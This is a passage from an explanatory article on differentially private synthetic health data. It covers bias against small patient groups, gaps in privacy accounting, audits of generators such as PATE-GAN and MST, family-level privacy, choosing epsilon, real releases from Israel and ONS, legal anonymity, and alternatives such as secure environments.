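In DP-SGD, clipping adds to the problem. Suppose a batch contains 95 patients with a common disease, whose gradients have length C, and five with a rare one. The model fits the rare patients badly, so their gradients have length 4C. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the rare patients contribute 20C out of a total length of 115C, or 17%. After clipping to length C, they contribute 5C out of 100C, or 5%. With σ = 1, the noise in any direction has standard deviation C, which is 20% of the rare patients' combined clipped gradient but only about 1% of the common patients'.

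Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested how three DP generators affect small groups. One of their datasets covered 49,983 discharges from Texas hospitals and included the patients' age, sex and race. The task was to predict which patients would stay a week or more, as 19.5% did. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten datasets from each.

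| Generator | Size of small groups in the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Too large, and more so as ε fell |
| DP-WGAN | About right for two groups at ε above 0.1, but less reliable for many groups |
| PATE-GAN | Too small, and sometimes almost absent |

PrivBayes makes groups more equal in size (the "Robin Hood" effect) because setting negative counts to zero inflates small cells. PATE-GAN makes them less equal (the "Matthew" effect) because each of its teachers trains on only a few members of a small group and may never learn to classify them as real. When one sex was cut to less than a quarter of the Texas patients, PATE-GAN hardly generated that sex, except at ε = 0.01. In a test on handwritten digits, it produced no 8s when 8s were a tenth as common as the most frequent digit. It also produced none without DP, so privacy noise was not the only cause.

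Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy for the less common sex, whether the generator had made that group too large or too small. Accuracy fell for nearly all groups defined by age, sex and race together, and results varied most for the smallest groups.

At ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN also created a false association between sex and length of stay. Ganev and colleagues had balanced the Texas data so that the two were unrelated. A researcher using the synthetic data could have concluded that men and women needed different lengths of treatment.

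DP also widened the gap in error rates between ethnic groups in Ramesh and colleagues' study of clinical notes, and generators of gene expression data lost the patterns of the rarest leukaemias. Räisä and colleagues' method can show the resulting uncertainty but can't remove it. Some of its synthetic census datasets contained no high earners of a particular race, which made the confidence intervals for that group extremely wide. There is still little direct evidence on rare diseases, and Ganev and colleagues left out combined groups with fewer than 25 members, which are probably the worst affected.

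### What errors could do to care

A false association could lead doctors to change a treatment that works. In the stroke example, an interval that misses the true effect of aspirin could make the drug look harmful, or far more protective than it is. If researchers act on such a result without checking it, patients could lose a useful drug or receive one that does nothing for them. Checking it first may limit the harm to a wasted study.

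Missing associations are harder to notice because nobody has a result to check. A drug might cause a serious side effect mainly in one small ethnic group. If the generator shrinks that group or blurs its outcomes, the drug will look equally safe for everyone, and researchers will have no reason to ask the hospital for a closer look at the real data. A generator that inflates small groups could instead make a rare disease look common enough to justify screening healthy people.

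## Does the stated guarantee hold?

Hospitals accept less accurate data in return for a privacy guarantee, but a published ε may not describe the protection patients get. The calculation may leave out steps that used the real data, or the software may contain errors. The guarantee may also cover only one record when a patient has many records, or several relatives, in the dataset.

### Steps outside the accounting

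Before training a generator, someone has to choose the range of each column, its list of categories and the bins for continuous values. Many programs take these directly from the real data. If only one patient has a certain value, such as a rare diagnosis, the list then includes that value only if the patient is in the training set. Anyone who sees it in the synthetic data may know for certain that the patient took part, whatever the stated ε.

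Both large comparisons of gene expression generators left such steps out of the privacy accounting. For the count-based methods, Chen and colleagues divided each gene's values at the quartiles of the real data, then replaced each bin in the synthetic data with the exact average of the real values in it. With 958 genes and four bins per gene, the output could contain 3,832 noiseless averages of real patients' values. Homer and colleagues attacked averages of this kind, but they had many more of them.

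Chen and colleagues also treated the share of patients in each disease class as public and tuned the VAE by trying combinations of settings. They acknowledge that all these steps would need DP in practice, and that this could greatly reduce utility because the samples are small. Öztürk and colleagues likewise chose the bins for DP-PGM, their version of Private-PGM, without DP, so its ε of 4 does not cover that step.

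A team can account for privacy loss across the whole process, including preprocessing. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) allocates 10% of the privacy budget to choosing bins and categories and 90% to AIM. Compared with runs on tables that already had fixed categories, errors were lower for mostly categorical data and higher for mostly numerical data.

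Gene expression data is entirely numerical and has far more columns. Their method uses the exponential mechanism to find each gene's median, then the median of each half. Suppose a team used a tenth of an ε of 4 to find the quartiles of 978 genes this way, in a breast cancer training set with only about 219 patients in each quarter. A typical cut point would be about 90 patients away from its correct position. Taking the bins from public expression data would avoid this problem.

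DP-CTGAN included its preprocessing in the privacy accounting, which is why it could not run reliably below an ε of about 45. Its ε of 50 therefore covers preprocessing, which DP-PGM's ε of 4 does not.

Öztürk and colleagues did not count two other methods in that comparison as DP, although a reader who saw only "DP-SGD" or "ε = 4" could easily assume that both were. The diffusion model used DP-SGD, but at its noise multiplier of 0.00001, a single update has an ε of about 5 billion for any patient in the batch. P-NMF grouped patients into clusters and added noise to each cluster's average gene activity, using an ε of 4, but it found the clusters and fitted everything else without noise.

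Tuning increases the total privacy loss because it means training many generators on the same patients' data. If a team tries 20 settings at ε = 5 each and publishes the best result, adding up the runs gives a total ε of 100. Tighter accounting methods give a lower total, but it still exceeds 5. Ganev and colleagues kept the default settings partly for this reason when they compared graphical and deep models.

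### How an audit works

An audit tests whether attacks on a generator succeed more often than its stated ε allows. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, one with a target record and one without, and trains many generators on each. An attack then guesses which dataset each generator was trained on. DP limits the attack's true positive rate to e^ε · FPR + δ, so the auditor can rearrange this to get a lower limit on the real ε:

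ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

A similar formula uses the attack's success at recognising that the target was absent, and the auditor takes the larger result.

Suppose the auditor tests 400 generators trained with the target and 400 trained without it. The attack detects the target in 320 of the first group (80%) and wrongly reports it in 20 of the second (5%). These rates imply that ε is at least ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Chance may have inflated this estimate, so the auditor recalculates it using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the first rate (75.7%) and the upper end for the second (7.6%), which gives 2.3. If the software's stated ε is 1, the code or the theory behind it is almost certainly wrong.

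The number of generators limits what an audit can detect. With 400 on each side, even an attack that never made a mistake would only show that ε is at least 4.7. An audit of this size therefore can't reveal an error in software that claims an ε of 8.

### Six versions of PATE-GAN

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by some of its inventors. At a stated ε of 1, all six leaked more than that guarantee allows, even when the attacker saw only synthetic data and the target was a real record from a cervical cancer dataset. The researchers found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs in the code.

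PATE-GAN's guarantee requires each teacher to train on a separate group of patients. Only two of the implementations did this correctly:

| Implementation | Division of patients among teachers | Noise and accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' code, 2019 | No teachers; one discriminator saw everyone | Did not track the budget |
| Inventors' code, 2021 | All teachers saw the same group | Added too little noise |
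| Synthcity | Every teacher eventually saw everyone | Understated ε |
| Alan Turing Institute | No teachers; one discriminator saw everyone | Did not track the budget |
| Borealis AI | Correct | Overstated ε |
| SmartNoise | Correct | Overstated ε |

Some of the mistakes were small. The 2019 code used ^ to raise a number to a power, but in Python that symbol means bitwise XOR. The Turing Institute's version multiplied where it should have divided. Four of the six implementations also took the range of each column directly from the real data.

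The results for Borealis AI and SmartNoise are harder to explain. Both implementations overstate ε, which should make them stop training too early without weakening privacy. Yet both leaked far more than an ε of 1 allows. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and the original PATE's. If so, even a faithful implementation of the published algorithm could leak too much.

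Some of PATE-GAN's published accuracy also seems to come from information that its privacy accounting leaves out. The 2019 code requires the user to supply the exact class proportions of the training data. In one credit dataset, 0.17% of the records belong to the rarer class. With the exact proportions, classifiers trained on the synthetic data had an average AUC of 0.876, close to the 0.874 in the original paper. Without them, the AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing.

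This weakens some of the evidence for neural networks on wide tables. PATE-GAN often did best at classification in the comparison of graphical and deep models, but Ganev and colleagues took its code from the repository that holds the 2019 version. If they used that version, the results do not show what PATE-GAN can achieve at the stated ε.

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro reported the errors to the developers in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although Synthcity and SmartNoise each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

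### Audits of other generators

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DP-WGAN. Four of the six took categories or ranges directly from the real data. One of the four was DataSynthesizer, which Winzell and colleagues later used on Alzheimer's cohorts.

Synthcity's DP-WGAN reused one random seed, so its noise was identical in every run and hid nothing. Another DP-WGAN had an error in its early-stopping rule, even though experts had checked the code for a US government competition.

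The audit results also depended on what the attacker could access. For MST at a stated ε of 4, an attacker who saw only the synthetic data obtained a lower bound on ε of 0.00, which would suggest that nothing leaked, but an attacker who also saw the fitted model obtained 3.10. For DP-WGAN, the audit was tight only when the attacker could insert their own gradients during training.

Audits in 2026, which expressed the guarantee as a single number, μ, came much closer to the theoretical limits. A generator satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling whether the target took part is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) tested both methods at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The software's accounting gives μ = 0.45 for these settings, so no attack should have an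 AUC above about 0.62. They measured a μ of at least 0.43.

The test was as easy as possible for the attacker. The training data had ten identical records, with or without one more that differed from them in every column. The generators measured only single variables, and the attacker saw the noisy counts. Earlier audits at this ε had found no leakage, partly because their decision thresholds produced too many false positives.

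Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues then audited a version of AIM that chooses its own tables, as it does in normal use. Across 10,000 trained models, they measured a μ of 0.50 against a theoretical limit of 0.53. The guarantee appears to hold for this version of AIM, though the measured privacy loss for the most exposed record is close to the limit.

Training thousands of models is impractical for a large neural network. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) derives a lower limit on ε from a single training run. Each of many candidate records enters the training set with probability p, and an attack then picks out the ones it thinks were included. If it picks m records with equal confidence, the limit at 95% confidence is

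ε ≥ ln(A(1 − p) / (p(1 − A))),

where A is the share of correct picks minus √(ln 20 / 2m). With p = 1/2 and 500 picks, of which 70% are correct, A is 0.645 and ε must be at least 0.6. This makes audits affordable for more developers, but the result still depends on the strength of the attack. An audit can prove that a guarantee is false but can't prove that it is true.

### Relatives and repeated records

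Even when ε is correct, the guarantee may apply to the wrong unit, such as a record instead of a patient. In the cancer cohorts that Öztürk and colleagues used, each patient contributed one sample, so protecting a record also protected the patient. In datasets with many clinical notes or cells per person, protecting a single record does not protect the person.

Relatives raise a similar problem because they share DNA. Suppose that four members of a family are in a dataset, and a hospital trains a generator with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each person. Removing one of them changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from δ. Removing all four, one after another, can change it by a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981. For the family as a group, ε is therefore 4 × 2 = 8. The δ grows faster still, to

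10⁻⁵ · (e⁸ − 1) / (e² − 1) ≈ 0.005.

If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts at even odds could become at most 88% sure that one person took part, but up to 99.97% sure that the family of four did. The exact calculation is less extreme for one release protected by Gaussian noise, where the best possible attack has an AUC of about 0.64 for one person and 0.92 for all four.

The family's result matters if the attacker wants to learn something its members share, such as a variant that raises cancer risk. Refusing to take part may not protect someone whose parents and siblings are all in the dataset. The individual guarantee still holds, because the release would look much the same with or without that person's own record.

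A hospital can protect families by treating each one as a single unit and combining the relatives' gradients before clipping, as it would for one patient's repeated admissions. For tables of counts, protecting a family of four takes about four times as much noise as protecting one person with the same guarantee. The hospital also has to know who is related to whom and decide which relatives to count as family, since even distant cousins can share DNA.

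### Changing the definition for correlated data

Another proposal would change the definition of DP to account for correlations. One version adds more noise when other people's data depends more strongly on the target's. If a person has three siblings in the dataset, each with a correlation of 0.5, the sensitivity grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 4. Other versions apply the idea within a genome and use public data on linkage disequilibrium to decide which SNPs to release and how much noise to add.

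Rahimian and Fritz object that relaxing the definition of differential privacy to allow for correlated SNPs sacrifices the formal guarantee. The relaxation also often requires complex extra processing and outside data. The standard definition makes no assumptions about how patients' data is distributed, whereas a guarantee based on correlations holds only if the assumed correlations are right. Public reference data may not match a hospital's patients, and an attacker who knows a family well may be able to infer more than the assumed correlations would allow.

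It is also not obvious which correlations a new privacy definition should cover. Many facts about a patient follow from patterns in the whole population, and hiding all of those facts would defeat the purpose of sharing the data. For close relatives, treating the family as one privacy unit seems better. This may need more noise, but it requires no model of inheritance, and ε keeps its usual meaning. Correlations between one person's own SNPs need no new definition if the guarantee covers the whole genome as one record.

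### Does a large ε still protect patients?

Some researchers see value in a large ε because it can stop known attacks. In both gene expression comparisons, attacks did little better than guessing even at the largest ε tested (100 in one, 50 in the other). Modest noise may be enough to prevent a network from memorising most patients.

Neither team claims that this makes a large ε safe. Chen and colleagues consider values of 50 and 100 generally too high to count as strictly private. Öztürk and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the attacks they tried, and suggest that hospitals can largely avoid stronger attacks by keeping the generator secret. Secrecy would stop an attacker from reading the generator's weights, but an attacker who knows the training method could still train shadow models.

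The MST audit is a good reason for caution, because the same generator appeared to leak nothing under one attack and nearly its full ε under another. Also, an attack that always recognised 1% of the training patients and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of only 0.505. In the breast cancer cohort, that 1% would be about nine people in each training set, probably those with the most unusual profiles.

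Adding noise with a large ε is probably safer than adding none, and a hospital might reasonably do so as an extra precaution for data shared only with approved researchers. But the hospital can't then tell patients that mathematics protects them from attacks nobody has tried, and that protection is the main reason to use DP instead of relying on tests.

Hospitals can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting ε by setting a limit on attack success and calculating the noise from it. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues did this for AIM, measuring attack success by the largest possible gap between an attack's true and false positive rates. On the Adult census data, this gave 51% better utility than choosing ε first and converting it, at the same level of risk. The method removes unnecessary noise but does not strengthen a weak guarantee.

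## What has been released, and under which rules?

The best-documented public release of DP synthetic health data is a table of births in Israel. In December 2026 it was the only synthetic health dataset in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by the privacy blogger Ted. He warns that the list is almost certainly incomplete. PrivBayes, which does not use a neural network, generated the table. No hospital or public body appears to have released health or genomic data from a deep generator trained with DP.

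### Israel's birth registry

Israel's Ministry of Health published the table in February 2024. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel’s National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2024) describe how they designed the table with people inside and outside the ministry.

The real data covered 165,915 births in 2014. Each record had six fields: the month of birth, the baby's sex and weight, the length of the pregnancy, the mother's age and how many times she had given birth. The unit of privacy was one birth of a single baby, so the guarantee covers mother and child together. The guarantee is weaker for the few women who gave birth twice that year.

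Before making the data, the team and the ministry agreed on eight acceptance criteria. These covered the accuracy of common statistics and how well the released records could be matched to similar real ones. The team used a method called private selection, which Liu and Talwar published in 2019, to find a dataset that passed. In outline, it works like this:

1. Pick a generator and its settings at random from a fixed list.
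2. Train the generator with DP and produce a dataset.
3. Score the dataset on the criteria, adding noise to the scores.
4. If it passes, publish it and stop. Otherwise discard it and try again.

Normally every extra attempt adds to the total ε. Private selection costs only about twice as much as one attempt, however many it makes, because nobody outside sees the failures. The chance that it publishes a particular dataset x is

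Pr[one attempt produces x and x passes] / Pr[one attempt passes].

Adding or removing one birth changes the numerator and denominator by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The overall ε was 9.98, so each attempt, including the noisy scores, could have an ε of at most 4.99.

The team considered two deep generators, DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN, but kept only PrivBayes settings in the final list. This table suited PrivBayes well. If the generator had an ε of 4, used half of it on four three-variable tables, and divided each variable into ten ranges, the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 6 births, against an average count of 166. In the Alzheimer's cohort, where the PrivBayes algorithm performed poorly, the noise was larger than the average count.

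The code reused parts of two open-source DP libraries, and Ted notes that the team fixed some vulnerabilities in them. Reviewers examined the work before the ministry published the data.

An ε of 9.98 is a weak formal guarantee. In the worst case, an attacker who was 1% sure that a birth was in the data could become 99.5% sure. A real attacker would probably learn far less, because the file has only six fields and someone looking for a particular mother would need to know most of them already. That reasoning would not apply to a table with hundreds of columns or to a genome.

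### Other projects

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes its work on a much larger dataset in *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality*. The dataset links the 2011 census of England and Wales to deaths up to 2019 and has about 55 million rows and 60 columns. The report does not mention a public release.

ONS had experimented with DP GANs before, but this time it chose MST, the count-based method that connects all the variables in a tree. One reason was that staff could draw the tree and show it to the people responsible for the data. Those people could see which relationships the synthetic data would keep and ask staff to add or remove some, which would probably be hard to do from a neural network's weights.

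At ε = 1, the synthetic data matched single columns almost perfectly and most pairs of columns well. But MST could not measure any table with more than a million cells. With over ten thousand codes for causes of death, a table of the two main cause-of-death columns exceeded that limit, so the link between them was lost. ONS also repeated a published analysis of life expectancy by sex and ethnic group. The estimates for each group were fairly close, if slightly too high, but the gaps between groups, which researchers studying health inequality would mostly want, were unreliable.

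ONS added no noise to these published comparisons with the real data, and it compared datasets at several values of ε before choosing one. Strictly, its ε of 1 covers neither step. The extra leak is probably tiny with 55 million people, but a small hospital that did the same would run a larger risk. The Israeli team avoided this by adding noise to its scores.

Synthetic data from the study of students' sleep and stress also went online, after Ghasemizade and colleagues showed that simple matching could re-identify participants in the version without names. For gene expression, the closest thing to a release is the count-based data at ε = 10 that the Health Privacy Challenge organisers gave attackers for practice.

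Outside health, Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration published synthetic records of trafficking victims and perpetrators at ε = 12.

### How a data holder can choose ε

One approach is to set a minimum accuracy and find the smallest ε that achieves it. According to ONS, the US Census Bureau did this for its 2020 redistricting data and arrived at an ε of 19.61. This ensures that the data is useful, but how much protection people get then depends on how much accuracy users need.

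Another approach starts from risk. The data holder decides how sure an attacker may become, given how sure they were beforehand. If p is the attacker's belief before the release and r the highest acceptable belief afterwards, then with δ = 0

ε = ln[ r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) ].

For example, a hospital might accept that an attacker who is 1% sure that someone was a patient could become 10% sure. That gives ε = ln 11, or about 2.4. The same ε would let an attacker who was 50% sure become 92% sure, so the hospital has to consider several starting levels of certainty.

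ONS based its upper limit for ε on its existing procedures, which alter small counts, in some cases all those below ten, before publication. The data owners therefore agreed that the noise in each cell should have a standard deviation of at least 10, which allowed an ε of up to 6.35. Tests with ε up to 20 showed little improvement above 1, so they chose 1, which meant noise of about 56 people per cell.

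The rule is easy to explain, but it limits only the noise in one cell, not the number of tables. A release with 100 times as many tables and noise of 10 per cell would satisfy the same rule, but its ε would be far higher. The rule worked here because the team also calculated the total ε.

### What the guidance says

The main US guidance is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as SP 800-226. NIST says the guidelines should help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could be re-identified. When Near, Darais and colleagues presented the draft in 2023, they listed four hazards: setting and interpreting ε, buggy algorithms, systemic bias and poor security.

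OpenDP, a project that develops open-source DP software, points out that neither the draft nor the international standard ISO/IEC 20889 explains how to choose a privacy budget. An older NIST blog post says researchers have recommended values around 1, but there is no consensus.

The UK Information Commissioner's 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies also leaves the decision to the data holder. The Commissioner asks organisations to assess whether people could be identified from synthetic data, and suggests DP as one way to reduce that risk.

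Without a rule, a data holder can look at what others have done. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public collection of real uses and their settings, which NIST has proposed to host. Comparing these settings takes care because ε can cover different periods. Ted compares a system with an ε of 0.2 per person per day to one with an ε of 3 per person per month. The first protects a single day better, but over 30 days its ε adds up to 6, so the second protects the whole month better. Copying others could also make large values of ε seem normal just because they are common.

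### Is the data anonymous in law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it using means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. DP synthetic data can pass this test, but using DP does not guarantee that it will. Training the generator counts as processing personal data, so a hospital needs a legal basis for that step even if the output is anonymous.

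The EU's Court of Justice clarified part of the test in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. It held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. The ruling may help a hospital that sends synthetic data to one research group under contract. It helps less with a public download, because the recipients include anyone with a good reference dataset or a relative's genome.

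A hospital that publishes the generator itself also faces the question of whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. DP and the results of attacks on the model are both relevant evidence.

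In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) offers two ways to de-identify data. The first requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone (Giuffrè and Shung, 2023, *Harnessing the power of synthetic data in healthcare*). The list does not mention DNA, although a few dozen SNPs can identify a person. It does include dates more precise than a year, so a cautious lawyer might object to the month of birth even in a table of synthetic births like Israel's.

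The second way is for a qualified expert to determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. This suits DP better, because the expert can use ε, the results of attacks and the unit of privacy as evidence. The same file can still have a different legal status under HIPAA and the GDPR. Giuffrè and Shung note that data encrypted with a patient key may count as de-identified under HIPAA but remain personal data under the GDPR.

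Neither the GDPR nor the HIPAA rule sets a value of ε at which data becomes anonymous. A fixed value would be hard to justify because the same ε protects a patient far less if it covers one clinical note instead of all their records. Legal anonymity also depends on what real attackers are likely to do, whereas ε limits what the strongest imaginable attacker could learn. A dataset with a large ε may therefore be legally anonymous because no realistic attack works, but the data holder then has to show this with evidence other than ε. If ε per patient is small, the differential privacy theorem provides most of the evidence.

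### Secure environments

In a secure research environment, approved researchers log in to a protected computer system and analyse the real records there. They can't download the records, and staff usually check their results before releasing them.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, makes secure environments the standard route for reusing health data in research. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Researchers will apply to a national body for access, work in a secure environment, and take out only data that is not personal. They can also ask the body for statistics without seeing any records. Synthetic data could leave the environment if it counted as anonymous, so the regulation makes it more pressing to settle whether it legally does.

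Secure environments let researchers analyse the real data, so findings on rare diseases, correlations between genes, and p-values are as reliable as the original study allows. The drawbacks are slow approval, the cost of running the system and the need to trust both researchers and staff. Results can also leak information about participants, since even a harmless-looking table of allele frequencies is open to Homer and colleagues' attack. Lifebit, a company that sells software for this kind of research, reports that in May 2026 approved researchers exported data on individual UK Biobank participants through the platform's own permitted process. Lifebit has a commercial interest in the subject, but output checks are supposed to prevent the kind of incident it describes.

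### Federated analysis

In federated analysis, the records stay at each hospital and the researcher sends code to run there. To find an average blood pressure, each hospital returns its total and its number of patients, and a coordinator divides the combined total by the combined number of patients. The result is exactly the same as with pooled records. Fitting a model works similarly, except that the hospitals return gradients and repeat the process many times.

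Keeping records at each hospital is a good option when the law or hospital policy prevents them from leaving, and it lets studies of rare diseases combine patients from many places. But the hospitals have to record their data in the same way, and a researcher who can't see the records may not notice errors in them. It also doesn't make the results private. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, its "total" is that patient's measurement. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution from the coordinator, and DP noise can protect the combined result.

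### Private answers to specific questions

A data holder can also answer questions directly, adding noise to each answer. LinkedIn does this for marketers, and its system is the only interactive one on Ted's list. Each query has an ε of 0.15, and a cap limits each analyst's total to 34.9 per month. Google instead published a fixed set of statistics on searches for medical symptoms, with an ε of 1.68 per user per day.

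Direct answers are more accurate than synthetic data when there are few questions. If ONS had used its ε of 1 on a single count, the noise would have been about 6 people instead of 56. With k counts sharing that ε, the noise grows to about 6√k, so it reaches 56 at around 80 counts. Beyond that, the synthetic data has less noise for the tables that MST measured, and it can be used to answer any number of questions. For tables that MST did not measure, the answers may be wrong for reasons unrelated to noise.

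| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP synthetic data | Anyone can use it, with any software | Loses small groups and unmeasured relationships | Teaching, writing code, exploring broad patterns |
| Secure environment | Exact analysis of real records | Slow access; relies on trust and output checks | Research that may affect treatment |
| Federated analysis | Combines hospitals without moving records | Needs matching data formats; results can still leak | Rare diseases and studies across borders |
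| DP answers | Most accurate DP option for a few questions | The privacy budget runs out | Planned statistics and public dashboards |

A hospital can combine synthetic data with a secure environment, for example by letting researchers write their code on the synthetic data and then run it on the real records. For research that could change how doctors treat patients, a secure environment seems the safer default, because errors in DP synthetic data are hard for outsiders to detect. Synthetic data is easier to justify for students, software developers and others whom a hospital could never vet individually, and they can usually tolerate the loss of a correlation found in the real data.
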